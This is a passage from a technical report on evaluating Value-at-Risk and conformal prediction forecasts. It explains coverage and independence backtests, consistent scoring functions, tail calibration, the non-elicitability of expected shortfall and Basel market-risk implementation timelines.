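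Basel's one-day horizon avoids the overlap, but the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision says it uses this horizon because large trading banks change their positions so much within a few days that a ten-day loss provides little information about the portfolio the model measured. However, the 250-day windows overlap when a supervisor checks them every quarter, so a cluster of five exceedances can keep a bank in the amber zone for most of a year. The probability that a correct model enters that zone at least once over several years is much higher than the 10.8% for a single window.

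## Testing whether exceedances cluster or can be predicted

The constant bound in the opening example usually passes Kupiec's rate test, even though nearly all its exceedances fall in turbulent months. A reviewer can detect this failure only by testing the timing of the exceedances as well as their number.

If a forecast is correct given everything known the day before, then nothing known the day before can help predict an exceedance. Some backtests of this property use whether there was an exceedance the day before, others use the time since the last exceedance, and others use the VaR forecast and other predictors.

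### Christoffersen's Markov test

Christoffersen's 1998 test checks whether an exceedance is more or less likely on the day after another one. The reviewer takes every pair of consecutive days and counts the four possible combinations. Suppose a 99% VaR had 34 exceedances in 1,751 days, with four of them on the day after another and none on the first or last day. The 1,750 pairs are then as follows.

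| | No exceedance today | Exceedance today |
|---|---|---|
| No exceedance yesterday | $n_{00}$ = 1,686 | $n_{01}$ = 30 |
| Exceedance yesterday | $n_{10}$ = 30 | $n_{11}$ = 4 |

The chance of an exceedance was $\hat p_{01}$ = 30/1,716 = 1.7% after a day without one and $\hat p_{11}$ = 4/34 = 11.8% after a day with one. The overall rate was $\hat p$ = 34/1,750 = 1.9%. As in Kupiec's test, the statistic is twice the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. It compares a model with two separate chances to a model with a single one:

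$$LR_{\mathrm{ind}} = 2\left[n_{00}\ln\frac{1-\hat p_{01}}{1-\hat p} + n_{01}\ln\frac{\hat p_{01}}{\hat p} + n_{10}\ln\frac{1-\hat p_{11}}{1-\hat p} + n_{11}\ln\frac{\hat p_{11}}{\hat p}\right].$$

In the example this gives

$$2\,[3.34 - 3.17 - 3.17 + 7.20] = 8.4.$$

The 5% critical value is again 3.84, so the test clearly rejects independence. There were four back-to-back exceedances, whereas 34 exceedances scattered at random would produce only 0.7 on average.

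The independence test doesn't use α, so a forecast with entirely the wrong rate can pass it. Christoffersen's joint test adds the rate statistic:

$$LR_{\mathrm{joint}} = LR_{\mathrm{rate}} + LR_{\mathrm{ind}} = 12.3 + 8.4 = 20.7.$$

The joint test has two degrees of freedom and a critical value of 5.99. It can pass a forecast that clearly fails one of its two parts, so the reviewer should look at both. For example, a forecast with a rate statistic of 0.1 and an independence statistic of 5 fails the independence test but passes the joint one.

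Clustering also distorts Kupiec's rate test, which assumes independent exceedances. When exceedances come in bursts, their number varies more from one period to the next, and the test may reject a forecast whose long-run rate is right. Simulations of 90% prediction intervals in *Conformal Coverage of Time Series* (2026) showed that a coverage test that ignored this dependence would often reject correct coverage. With a standard error that allowed for dependence, the test rejected it about as often as intended.

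### What the Markov test cannot detect

The Markov test compares each day only with the day before. If all 34 exceedances fell on alternate days within a single stretch of 67 days, and the other 1,684 days had none, no exceedance would directly follow another, so $n_{11}$ would be zero and the statistic only 1.35. The test would not reject independence, even though the exceedances are heavily clustered. A reviewer can partly fix this by conditioning on whether there was an exceedance in the past week instead of the past day.

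The test often misses even ordinary clusters. In the opening example, a turbulent day has a 10% chance of an exceedance, so the 100 turbulent days contain only about one back-to-back pair on average. With ten exceedances in 1,000 days, the test rejects only if there are at least two such pairs. Across all possible outcomes, it rejects the constant bound only about 35% of the time.

One year of data contains even less information. If a 99% VaR has three exceedances in 250 days, the test rejects only if two of them fall on consecutive days, which gives a statistic of 5.4. If an exceedance raised the chance of another the next day to 10%, while the overall rate stayed at 1%, only about one year in five would contain two exceedances in a row.

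Some exceedances follow a calendar or time-of-day pattern. In *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data*, Clements and Taylor (2003) studied intraday FTSE 100 futures data and found the original Markov test inappropriate when volatility follows a regular cycle. They considered a modified Markov test and a regression-based test.

### Waiting times between exceedances

Duration tests use the number of days from one exceedance to the next. If the daily chance is always α, the waiting time $D$ follows a geometric distribution:

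$$\Pr(D = d) = (1-\alpha)^{d-1}\alpha.$$

If 99% VaR forecasts are correct, the average wait between exceedances is 100 days, and the chance of one tomorrow doesn't depend on how long ago the last one occurred. Clustering produces too many short waits and a few very long ones. In the example with alternate days, all 33 waits last two days, although only about 4% of waits should be that short.

To test for clustering, the reviewer fits a distribution, often the Weibull, in which the daily chance of an exceedance can change with $d$, the number of days since the last one. In the Weibull distribution, this chance is proportional to $d^{\,b-1}$. If $b = 1$, the chance is constant. If $b = 0.5$, it is five times as high one day after an exceedance as 25 days after. The reviewer then uses a likelihood ratio test to check whether $b$ differs from 1.

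Christoffersen and Pelletier (2004), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, introduced duration tests and found in realistic simulations that they had considerably better power than earlier tests. Duration tests are best suited to clusters that last for weeks and contain gaps. But a year of 99% forecasts usually provides only one or two complete waits between exceedances, so the tests need a longer record or a less extreme VaR to have this advantage. Ziggel, Berens and colleagues (2016) criticised both Markov and duration tests for considering only autocorrelation between exceedances, and proposed a test explicitly designed to detect clusters.

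### The dynamic quantile test

A test based only on hits cannot detect exceedances that fall on scattered announcement days. For this the reviewer needs Engle and Manganelli's dynamic quantile (DQ) test. It is a regression of the centred hit, $H_t = I_t - \alpha$, on anything the forecaster knew beforehand:

$$H_t = \delta + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\beta_k H_{t-k} + \gamma\,\mathrm{VaR}_t + \varepsilon_t.$$

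The forecast $\mathrm{VaR}_t$ can be used as a predictor because the bank issues it the day before. If the forecasts are correct, every coefficient is zero, including the constant. A positive $\beta_3$ means that exceedances tend to occur three days apart. A positive $\gamma$ means that exceedances are too common when VaR is high, as happens when the forecast rises too little in turbulent markets. The reviewer can also add squared returns, the volatility implied by option prices or the dates of announcements as predictors.

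Let $Z$ be the matrix with a row for each day and a column for the constant and each predictor, and let $\hat\Psi$ be the vector of estimated coefficients. The statistic is

$$DQ = \frac{\hat\Psi' Z'Z\,\hat\Psi}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}.$$

The numerator is the part of the sum of squared centred hits that the regression explains, and the denominator is the variance a hit would have if the forecasts were correct. In large samples the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per coefficient. When the regression has only a constant, the statistic is the square of the simpler exceedance-rate statistic that some software uses in place of Kupiec's.

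Take the announcement example, with ten exceedances in 1,000 days, all on the 100 announcement days and none directly after another. The Markov statistic is 0.2. A DQ regression on a constant and an indicator for announcement days gives

$$\frac{100 \times 0.09^2 + 900 \times 0.01^2}{0.0099} = 91,$$

against a critical value of 5.99. The DQ test is therefore the best choice when the reviewer suspects a particular predictor, but it can only detect patterns that the chosen predictors capture. For a constant bound, the VaR forecast itself is useless as a predictor because it never changes, so the reviewer has to supply a measure of volatility.

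The chi-squared approximation works badly for a 99% VaR in short samples. With a constant, four past hits and the VaR forecast, the regression has six coefficients and the critical value is 12.6. Over 250 days, two exceedances within four days of each other almost always push the test statistic above that value. Such a pair occurs in about 9% of years even if every forecast is correct, which alone makes a nominal 5% test reject too often.

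### The dynamic binary test

The DQ regression fits a straight line to an outcome that is either zero or one, so it can predict a negative chance of an exceedance. Dumitrescu, Hurlin and Pham (2012), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, proposed a dynamic binary test that keeps the predicted chance between zero and one. One of their seven versions, with a logistic curve, is

$$\Pr(I_t = 1 \mid \text{past}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s_t}}, \qquad s_t = c + b\,s_{t-1} + d\,I_{t-1} + g\,\mathrm{VaR}_{t-1}.$$

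The reviewer estimates the coefficients by maximum likelihood and uses a likelihood ratio to test whether $b$, $d$ and $g$ are zero and $c$ equals $\ln(\alpha/(1-\alpha))$, which is −4.6 for a 99% VaR. Yesterday's index $s_{t-1}$ gives the model a long memory, much as yesterday's variance does in GARCH. If $b$ is 0.9, the effect of an exceedance on the index fades by 10% a day, so one coefficient can describe a cluster that lasts for weeks, whereas the DQ test needs a separate coefficient for each lagged day.

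Dumitrescu and colleagues simulated returns from a GARCH model with Student-t errors and used historical simulation to make deliberately wrong 95% VaR forecasts. The version of their test with the lagged index and the lagged VaR, but no past hits, detected the faulty forecasts most often at every sample size they tried. This version is suited to catching the main fault of historical simulation, its slow reaction to rising volatility. But they say that several tests, including their own, had low power in this experiment, and conclude that no single backtest is best.

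The dynamic binary test sometimes couldn't be computed when its model included both the lagged index and past hits, because the predictors separated exceedance days perfectly from other days and the likelihood had no finite maximum. The simplest version, with only the constant and the lagged index, could always be computed, but its index doesn't respond to the data, so it tests little more than the exceedance rate.

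Estimation error affects these tests as well as the rate test. When Dumitrescu and colleagues estimated the GARCH model instead of using its true parameters, every test rejected correct forecasts too often. With 250 days for estimation, the problem was worse over 500 test days than over 250. They again correct for this by simulation, resampling the model's residuals, refitting the model to each artificial series, and using the 95th percentile of the resulting test statistics as the critical value. If a test uses only hits and estimation error is negligible, the reviewer can instead simulate many independent hit sequences with probability α.

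### How easily a constant bound passes

In *Reliable Value at Risk Estimations with Conformal Prediction*, Ivancevic, Nguyen and Luo (2025) ran the Kupiec and Christoffersen tests on returns simulated from GARCH-type models. One deliberately trivial forecaster used the 5% quantile of returns from an initial period as the 95% VaR on every later day. The table compares it with historical simulation on a rolling window. A p-value below 0.05 means the test rejects the forecasts.

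| Simulated market | Constant bound: exceedance rate | Constant bound: independence p-value | Historical simulation: exceedance rate | Historical simulation: independence p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5.75% | 0.58 | 5.50% | 0.02 |
| Mean-reverting | 5.80% | 0.61 | 5.30% | 0.08 |
| Highly volatile | 5.60% | 0.28 | 5.65% | 0.03 |
| Extreme clustering | 6.25% | 0.01 | 5.95% | 0.01 |

The constant bound passed both tests in three of the four markets and failed them only under extreme clustering. Historical simulation, which updates its bound, failed the independence test in three markets. Each row appears to come from a single simulated series, so these results don't show that the constant bound is better. A GARCH forecast passed every test. In the mean-reverting market the other two methods did too, and Ivancevic and colleagues conclude that the tests alone could not justify choosing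 GARCH there.

These conditions were much more favourable than those of a bank's usual backtest. The reported p-values imply about 2,000 test days with about 100 exceedances, whereas a year of 99% forecasts should produce only two or three. Even with 100 exceedances, the estimated chance of an exceedance the day after another has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. If volatility clustering raises that chance from 5% to 8%, the test will usually fail to detect it.

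### Applying the tests to conformal intervals

Researchers usually judge conformal methods by average coverage and interval width, without testing whether chance could explain the differences. But a one-sided conformal bound on a loss is a VaR forecast, and a two-sided interval also produces a hit sequence, with a one for every outcome outside it. If the interval has the right conditional coverage, the hits are independent and each occurs with probability α, as with a correct VaR forecast.

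Retzlaff, Schlembach and colleagues (2025) formally established this equivalence in *Testing Marginal and Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction for Non-Stationary Time Series*. They also applied VaR backtests to conformal intervals for synthetic, electricity and financial data, and found failures that average coverage and width had not shown, including intervals that adapted poorly to change. The dynamic binary test and a geometric test were especially useful for finding misses that depended on covariates or on drift in the data.

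The geometric test extends the duration approach by letting the chance of a miss depend on the forecast as well as on the time since the last miss. Snijders (2018), in *Backtesting VaR Estimates of HEAVY Models Using the Geometric-VaR Test*, confirmed that the original version for VaR has good power to detect several kinds of faulty forecast, though slightly less in small samples than earlier work reported.

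*Conformal prediction interval estimation and applications to day-ahead and intraday power markets* (Kath and Ziel, 2021) had already found a gap between the two kinds of coverage in forecasts of electricity prices. It applied Christoffersen's tests to each hour of the day separately. The 90% conformal intervals based on the lasso, a regression that drops weak predictors, passed the rate test for 23 of 24 hours in the Nordic day-ahead market and the joint test for 18. The counts were 24 and 14 in the German intraday market, and 22 and 9 in data from a forecasting competition. Fantazzini summarises this study and a similar one by saying that almost no model passed the conditional tests across all levels. This is a fair warning that models did not pass consistently, but it understates how many individual hours passed.

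For VaR, the reviewer should count only exceedances on the loss side. Feedback methods need extra care because their exceedances can be too evenly spaced, which the Markov test has almost no power to detect at 99%. For example, an exceedance is impossible while ACI's bound is infinite, and anyone who knows the rule can predict this.

### Coverage by volatility group

A simpler check is to sort the days by forecast volatility, divide them into groups and compare each group's exceedance rate with α. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) reports coverage this way for minute-by-minute returns on the euro, Brent crude oil and the S&P 500. Average coverage of the 90% intervals over the year was slightly below target for all three series, and the paper also gives separate figures for four events defined by trend and volatility.

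The reviewer must form the groups from information available before the loss. If the groups depend on the size of that day's price move, even a perfect forecast will seem to fail in the group with the largest moves, because exceedances are by definition large losses.

Groups are easy to explain to a risk committee, but they soon become small. With five groups of 350 days each, the expected number of exceedances of a correct 99% VaR is 3.5 per group. After a Bonferroni correction for five one-sided tests, a group needs at least nine exceedances, a rate of 2.6%, before the reviewer can reject the forecasts. If the true rate in the most volatile group were 3%, the test on that group would reject them about 72% of the time. A DQ regression on group indicators tests all the groups together.

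Grouping days by several predictors at once soon leaves too few days in each group. Five predictors with three bands each make 243 groups, so 1,750 days would leave about seven per group. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, instead train a classifier to estimate the probability of coverage from the predictors. They use half the data to build the prediction intervals. On the other half, they record whether each interval covered its outcome, fit the classifier to these results, and adjust its predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies.

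Their Conditional Validity Index is the average distance between estimated coverage and the target, and it splits into a part for too little coverage and a part for too much. With perfect estimates, the constant bound in the opening example would score 1.8 percentage points, half from too little coverage on turbulent days and half from too much on calm ones. But errors in the classifier also count as deviations, so even a perfect forecast will usually score above zero.

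*Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses a classifier to test conditional coverage, which fails if and only if some classifier can predict misses better than a constant forecast of α. In the opening example, always predicting a 1% chance of an exceedance gives an average logarithmic penalty of 0.056, and a classifier that recognised turbulent days would reduce it to 0.033. The reviewer should measure this improvement on days the classifier has not seen, because a flexible model can always find patterns in its training data.

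Both diagnostics need adapting for VaR. Zhou and colleagues assume independent observations and average their results over random splits. With daily losses, a random split puts neighbouring days from the same crisis in both the training and test sets, so the reviewer should train the classifier on earlier days and test it on later ones. A 99% VaR produces only about ten exceedances in 1,000 evaluation days, so a classifier with many predictors is more likely to find real patterns in the exceedances of a 95% VaR.

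## Ranking forecasts that pass the coverage tests

A bank may have to choose among several VaR forecasts that all pass the coverage tests. In the opening example, the correct bound, which follows volatility, passes Kupiec's test about 95% of the time, and the constant bound about 96%. A bound that is 11% too high every day halves the expected number of exceedances but still passes 56% of the time.

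Nolde and Ziegel (2017), in *Elicitability and backtesting*, found the same problem in a simulation with 5,000 daily forecasts of returns with skewed errors. Two GARCH-type models had almost exactly the right exceedance rate at 99%, even though they wrongly assumed symmetric errors when estimating volatility, before fitting a Pareto tail to the residuals. Nolde and Ziegel warn that a bank that only has to pass coverage tests has an incentive to hold as little capital as it can while still passing, instead of making its forecasts more accurate.

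### Why feedback methods pass the rate test

Kupiec's test assumes that exceedances are independent. Under that assumption, the number of exceedances of a correct 99% VaR over the 1,751 days of Schmitt's test period would have a mean of 17.5 and a standard deviation of 4.2. The test accepts counts from 11 to 26.

The feedback method ACI produces a much steadier count. As the proof of its long-run guarantee showed, the number of exceedances $N$ depends only on where the working level ends:

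$$N - \alpha T = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma}.$$

Suppose that the scores are independent and the calibration set is very large, so that each day's chance of an exceedance equals the working level. The updates then keep the level near α, with a variance of about $\gamma\alpha(1-\alpha)/2$. Dividing its standard deviation by γ gives

$$\mathrm{sd}(N) \approx \sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2\gamma}}.$$

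With γ = 0.005 and α = 1%, this is 1.0 exceedance instead of 4.2, and it doesn't grow as the test gets longer. If the bank issues ACI's infinite bounds, the count can never exceed 20, so the test cannot reject ACI for having too many exceedances. The test could reject ACI for having too few only if the working level rose to nearly 5%.

Simulations by Cuonzo and Deliu show the same effect at the 95% level. Across 500 series of autocorrelated returns with normal errors, the lower-tail coverage of a parametric forecast had a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, about what it would be if hits were independent. The standard deviation was 0.1 points for one-sided bounds corrected by ACI.

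ACI keeps the count of exceedances close to its target even with a very poor base forecaster, so a pass is partly built into the method. The distribution assumed by the test also doesn't describe ACI's counts. A reviewer could simulate the correct distribution and use that instead, but would still learn little about the forecast from the test.

While ACI keeps the count of exceedances steady, it also makes the chance of an exceedance vary from day to day. In the calculation above, that chance should be 1% every day, but under ACI it varies around 1% with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. A larger step size makes the count steadier and the daily chance more erratic, as simulations by Gui and colleagues also show.

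Cuonzo and Deliu argue that conformal methods have an advantage because they achieve coverage "ex ante by design", whereas traditional backtests check it after the fact. They are right that a bank needs coverage more than a test result, and feedback can provide that coverage when the model is wrong. In their simulation with skewed errors, lower-tail coverage was 93.7% for the parametric forecast and 95.1% for the ACI-corrected one-sided bounds, against a target of 95%.

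But for daily returns, which are not exchangeable, these methods guarantee only long-run average coverage. A bank can reasonably value that guarantee, but a reviewer learns little by testing average coverage and should instead test whether exceedances are predictable and compare the forecasts' scores.

### Scores that are lowest for the right quantile

A scoring function assigns a penalty to each pair of forecast and outcome. It is consistent for VaR if no other forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true VaR, and strictly consistent if every other forecast has a higher one. In this report's notation, Nolde and Ziegel give the family

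$$S(v, L) = \left(\alpha - \mathbf{1}[L > v]\right)G(v) + \mathbf{1}[L > v]\,G(L),$$

where $v$ is the bound, $L$ is the loss and $G$ is an increasing function. If $G(v) = v$, the score is

$$\alpha v + \max(L - v,\, 0).$$

This differs from the pinball loss only by $\alpha L$, which is the same for every forecast, so the two always give the same ranking. It is the sum of $\alpha$ times the bound and any loss in excess of the bound, so raising the bound increases the first term but can reduce the second.

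Suppose two forecasters issue 99% VaRs for 200 days, of which 180 are calm and 20 turbulent. Forecaster A sets the bound at 2% on calm days and 6% on turbulent ones. Forecaster B sets it at 4% every day. The only losses that exceed either forecaster's bound are 2.5% on a calm day, and 5% and 7% on turbulent days. Each forecaster has two exceedances, as many as expected.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
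|---|---|---|
| Sum of the daily bounds | 480 | 800 |
| 1% of that sum | 4.8 | 8.0 |
| Losses beyond the bound | 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 | 1.0 + 3.0 = 4.0 |
| Total score | 6.3 | 12.0 |

A has the better score because its bound is high on the days when large losses are likely. The next table gives expected results for the portfolio in the opening example.

| Bound | Average bound | Expected exceedances in 1,000 days | Expected daily pinball loss |
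|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.79% | 10 | 0.0320 |
| 11% too high every day | 3.09% | 5 | 0.0328 |
| 12% too low every day | 2.46% | 20 | 0.0335 |
| Constant | 3.85% | 10 | 0.0527 |

The constant bound has the right exceedance rate, but its pinball loss is 65% higher than that of the correct bound. A bound with twice the intended exceedances has a pinball loss only 5% higher. Pinball loss is much more sensitive to a bound that is high on the wrong days than to one at slightly the wrong level, so it complements the rate test but can't replace it.

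Two properties make consistent scores suitable for ranking. If two forecasts are both too high or both too low, the one closer to the true VaR has the lower expected score. If two forecasters both use their information perfectly, the one with more information has an expected score no higher than the other's. Nolde and Ziegel point out that coverage tests can lack this second property, since a forecaster who ignores useful information may still pass.

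Different consistent scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently, so a bank should choose the score before it sees the results. The pinball loss is measured in money or percentage points, so a few turbulent months can dominate the average. Choosing $G(v) = \log v$, which requires positive bounds, makes the difference between two forecasts' scores depend only on relative errors. An error of 10% then matters as much in a calm market as in a crisis.

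An infinite bound has an infinite pinball loss, so a feedback method that produces even one has an infinite average loss. Researchers usually replace infinite bounds with a finite maximum, and the ranking can depend on the maximum they choose.

For two-sided intervals, the usual choice is the interval score. An interval from $l$ to $u$ that should miss with probability $a$ gets the score

$$(u - l) + \frac{2}{a}\max(l - y,\, 0) + \frac{2}{a}\max(y - u,\, 0),$$

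where $y$ is the outcome. For a 98% interval from −3% to 3%, a loss of 4% gives a score of 6 + 100 × 1 = 106. The score equals $2/a$ times the sum of the pinball losses of the two ends, so a method can win by having a better bound on gains. A bank that needs VaR should score only the loss end.

### Whether the difference is more than luck

Exceedances are rare and add large amounts to the score, so a few days can decide which forecast has the lower average. The Diebold–Mariano test, which Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed in 1995, checks whether chance could explain the gap. The reviewer computes the difference between two forecasts' scores on each day, $d_t$, and then the statistic

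$$\frac{\bar d}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt{T}}.$$

Here $\bar d$ is the average difference, and $\hat\sigma$ is an estimate of its variability that allows for correlation between days. If the forecasts are equally good, the statistic is approximately standard normal in large samples. Retzlaff and colleagues used this test with interval scores to compare conformal methods.

In the version of the opening example where turbulent days are scattered at random, the daily score difference between the constant and correct bounds has a mean of 0.021 and a standard deviation of 0.167. Over 1,000 days, the statistic would be about 3.9 on average, which is strong evidence against the constant bound. For the bound that is 11% too high, the average statistic would reach 1.96 after about 4,000 days, or 16 years. Nolde and Ziegel found in their simulation that the rankings needed at least 1,000 test days to become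 reasonably stable, and they warn that 250 days can give badly distorted results.

Nolde and Ziegel describe a three-zone scheme in which supervisors could use the test to compare a bank's model with a standard one. The bank's model is in the red zone if its scores are significantly worse than the standard model's, in the green zone if they are significantly better, and in the yellow zone otherwise. To reach the green zone, a bank needs evidence that its model is better, whereas it passes an ordinary backtest if there is too little evidence against its model. In their simulation, under the pinball loss, the forecaster who knew the true process was in the green zone against every other method at the 99% level, including the two with nearly perfect exceedance rates.

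Ten forecasts make 45 pairs, so testing every pair would produce false alarms. The model confidence set, a method by Peter Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason, deals with this by testing the forecasts together:

1. Test whether all the remaining forecasts have the same expected score, usually by resampling blocks of consecutive days.
2. If the test rejects equality, remove the forecast that did worst relative to the others.
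3. Repeat until the test no longer rejects equality.

With a 5% significance level, the final set contains the best forecast with a probability of at least 95% in large samples. When the record is short, most of the forecasts often stay in the set because there is too little data to tell them apart, even if some are better than others.

### Why the lowest average is a poor criterion

Researchers often prefer the conformal method with the shortest average interval among those with the right coverage. Min, Lu and colleagues (2026) show how to manipulate this criterion in *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction*. In their example, 60% of patients recover within four years and 80% within five. One doctor tells every patient "zero to four years". Another says "zero to five years" with probability 75% and "zero years" otherwise. Both have 60% coverage, but the second doctor's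 intervals average 3.75 years instead of four.

The same trick works with many conformal methods. The forecaster issues an interval of zero length with probability $1-p$, and otherwise an interval with the higher coverage $(1-\alpha)/p$. This shortens the average interval whenever raising the coverage makes the intervals only slightly longer. Min and colleagues tried it on simulated data with two clusters of errors, using 80% intervals and $p$ = 0.96. The average length fell from 21.9 to 21.3, and coverage went from 79.2% to 79.9%.

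A further proposed measure, interval stability, is how much the interval for the same input changes when the forecaster runs the method again. It is useful for forests, neural networks and other methods with random steps, because a forecaster could retrain such a model many times and report the run with the shortest intervals.

A bank can lower its average VaR without using random numbers. In the opening example, suppose it sets the bound at 2.41% on calm days and 5.71% on turbulent days, instead of the correct 2.33% and 6.98%. The overall exceedance rate is still 1%, and the average bound falls from 2.79% to 2.74%. But the chance of an exceedance on a turbulent day is now 2.9%. Interval stability wouldn't detect this, because the bounds are the same in every run. Their pinball loss is 3.4% higher than that of the correct bounds, so with enough data, ranking by pinball loss would put the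 correct bounds first.

### Calibrated overall but wrong in the tail

Forecasts of the whole distribution of losses can be calibrated overall and still be unreliable for extreme losses. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, give an example in which outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each day the forecaster tosses a coin to decide whether to predict an even spread from −1 to 1 or from 0 to 2. The two errors cancel, so the forecasts pass the standard calibration check.

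The 99% VaR from these forecasts is 0.98 on half the days, when the chance of an exceedance is 2%, and 1.98 on the rest, when the chance is zero. The average chance is exactly 1%. A dynamic quantile test with the VaR as a predictor could detect the difference between the two kinds of day. But outcomes above 0.9 occur 10% of the time, and the forecasts give them an average probability of 30%.

To define tail calibration, let $F$ be the forecast distribution and $u$ a high threshold. For a loss above $u$, compute

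$$Z = \frac{F(L) - F(u)}{1 - F(u)},$$

the forecast probability that a loss beyond $u$ would be no larger than the one that occurred. In the basic version of the definition, the forecast is tail calibrated if, as $u$ approaches the largest possible loss,

$$\frac{\Pr(L > u)}{E[1 - F(u)]} \to 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr(Z \le p \mid L > u) \to p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

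The first condition requires extreme losses to occur as often as forecast, and the second requires them to be as severe as forecast. Allen and colleagues prove that neither this property nor ordinary calibration implies the other.

Their diagnostic plot combines the two conditions. For each $p$, the reviewer divides the number of losses above $u$ with $Z \le p$ by the expected number of losses above $u$, which is the sum of the forecast probabilities $1 - F(u)$ over all days. The curve of this ratio against $p$ should follow the diagonal. Its height at $p = 1$ is the actual number of losses above $u$ divided by the expected number. If the curve ends at one but lies below the diagonal before that, losses above $u$ are as common as forecast but larger than forecast, so the forecast tail is too light.

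Suppose standardised losses follow a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, but the forecaster assumes a normal distribution with the same variance. Losses exceed the normal 97.5% VaR on 2.6% of days, close to the intended 2.5%. They exceed the normal 99.9% VaR on 0.52% of days, about five times the intended rate. The plot would show this if the reviewer tried several thresholds, but 1,751 days contain only about 18 losses in the worst 1%. Allen and colleagues used a million simulated observations for some of their plots.

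Allen and colleagues cite a proof that no proper score, meaning a consistent score for whole distributions, can reliably distinguish the true distribution from one with the wrong tail. They also show that using several scores together doesn't help. Changing only the far tail hardly changes the expected score, because outcomes there are so rare.

A forecaster can also train a model to be calibrated in the tail. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, added a penalty for tail miscalibration to the usual training score. They tested it on forecasts of UK wind speeds from simple parametric models, neural networks and generative models. After ordinary training, none of the three types was tail calibrated, not even the more flexible ones. The penalty could make forecasts of extreme winds more reliable, but it worsened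 overall calibration and performance. A bank might accept this if it uses its model only for extreme losses and not also for everyday trading limits.

### A workable order of checks

Nolde and Ziegel recommend testing calibration first and then comparing scores with a standard model, such as filtered historical simulation with a flexible error distribution. For VaR, a reviewer can extend this to four checks, all on days that played no part in fitting or tuning the forecasts:

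1. **Rate.** Count exceedances at the required level and at a less extreme one. For a feedback method, a good count mainly confirms that the software works.
2. **Predictability.** Run a dynamic quantile test with the VaR forecast and a separate volatility measure, and compare exceedance rates across volatility groups. The size of any failure matters as well as its significance. With 10,920 days of Nasdaq returns, all six of Nolde and Ziegel's methods failed a test that used the 99% VaR forecast as a predictor, so a strict pass rule would have left nothing to rank.
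3. **Score.** Compare average pinball losses with those of a simple benchmark, using a Diebold–Mariano test for two forecasts or a model confidence set for more. If the bank also relies on more extreme levels, add the tail calibration plot.
4. **Cost.** Among the forecasts that the scores cannot separate, compare the average bound, its highest values, its jumps from day to day and the number of days on which it was infinite or capped. A bank that has to raise capital or cut positions whenever VaR jumps may reasonably choose a steadier bound with a slightly higher average.

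## Forecasting and testing expected shortfall

The checks so far all concern VaR, but the Basel standard now bases market-risk capital on 97.5% expected shortfall (ES) instead of 99% VaR. ES at this level is the average loss over the worst 2.5% of days. The Basel Committee, quoted by Wang, said the change was meant to capture tail risk more prudently and keep capital adequate in periods of market stress.

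VaR can also rise when two portfolios merge, as Ye and colleagues note. Suppose two independent positions each lose $10 million with probability 0.8% and nothing otherwise. Each has a 99% VaR of zero, but the chance that at least one loses money is about 1.6%, so their combined 99% VaR is $10 million. The 99% ES is $8 million for each position and about $10.1 million for both together. The ES of a merged portfolio never exceeds the sum of the separate ES figures.

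Nolde and Ziegel explain the choice of 97.5% for ES. For normal losses, 97.5% ES is 2.34 standard deviations and 99% VaR is 2.33, so moving from VaR to ES hardly affects the amount of capital. ES exceeds VaR by more when the tails are heavier. For Student-t losses with five degrees of freedom, the figures are 2.73 and 2.61, a difference of 5%.

None of the EU, the UK and the US had applied the change to capital by early December 2026. EU banks must follow the new market-risk rules from 1 January 2027. According to the Council of the EU, in June 2025 the European Commission used its last power to postpone them. In June 2026 the Commission instead adopted three years of relief, including a multiplier to offset increases in banks' capital requirements. According to the Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*, the relief also starts on 1 January 2027,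 unless the European Parliament or the Council objects.

The UK will apply most of its version of the rules from the same date, but its rules for banks' internal models will start a year later, on 1 January 2028, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA consults on adjustments to its market risk internal model approach* (2026).

In March 2026, US regulators proposed replacing their VaR-based measure with ES, the law firm Orrick (2026) reported. The proposal set no deadline for banks to comply, as Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) pointed out in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*. Schroeder (2026) reported in *Bowman* on 1 December that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expected the central bank to finalise the rules that month.

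### Why counting does not work

Losses should exceed a correct 97.5% VaR on 2.5% of days, whatever their distribution. ES has no such target. If the losses beyond VaR follow a generalised Pareto distribution with shape ξ, the chance that one of them also exceeds ES is

$$(1-\xi)^{1/\xi}.$$

The share of losses beyond VaR that also exceed ES is 37% for an exponential tail, 33% for a generalized Pareto tail with shape parameter ξ = 0.2, and 28% for one with ξ = 0.4. Losses should therefore exceed a correct 97.5% ES on 0.92%, 0.82% or 0.70% of days, respectively. A reviewer would have to know the shape of the tail to know which rate to test.

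Scoring ES forecasts is difficult because ES is not elicitable on its own. A risk measure is elicitable if there is a scoring function whose expected value is lowest only at the true value of the risk measure, for every distribution under consideration. VaR is elicitable because the pinball loss has this property, and the mean is elicitable because squared error does.

An example with two portfolios shows that ES is not elicitable. Portfolio A loses 10 every day. Portfolio B loses 20 with probability 1.25% and nothing otherwise. Both have a 97.5% ES of 10, since half of B's worst 2.5% of outcomes are losses of 20 and the other half are zero. If a coin toss decides each day which portfolio to hold, the worst 2.5% of outcomes consist of losses of 20, with probability 0.625%, and losses of 10, with probability 1.875%, so the ES is 12.5.

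Suppose a suitable scoring function existed. A forecast of 10 would have a lower expected score than a forecast of 12.5 for both A and B. With the coin toss, each forecast's expected score is the average of its expected scores for A and B, so 10 would again score lower than 12.5. But the true ES is now 12.5, so no such function exists. As Nolde and Ziegel explain, any elicitable risk measure that has the same value for two distributions must also have that value for any mixture of the two.

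### Scoring VaR and ES together

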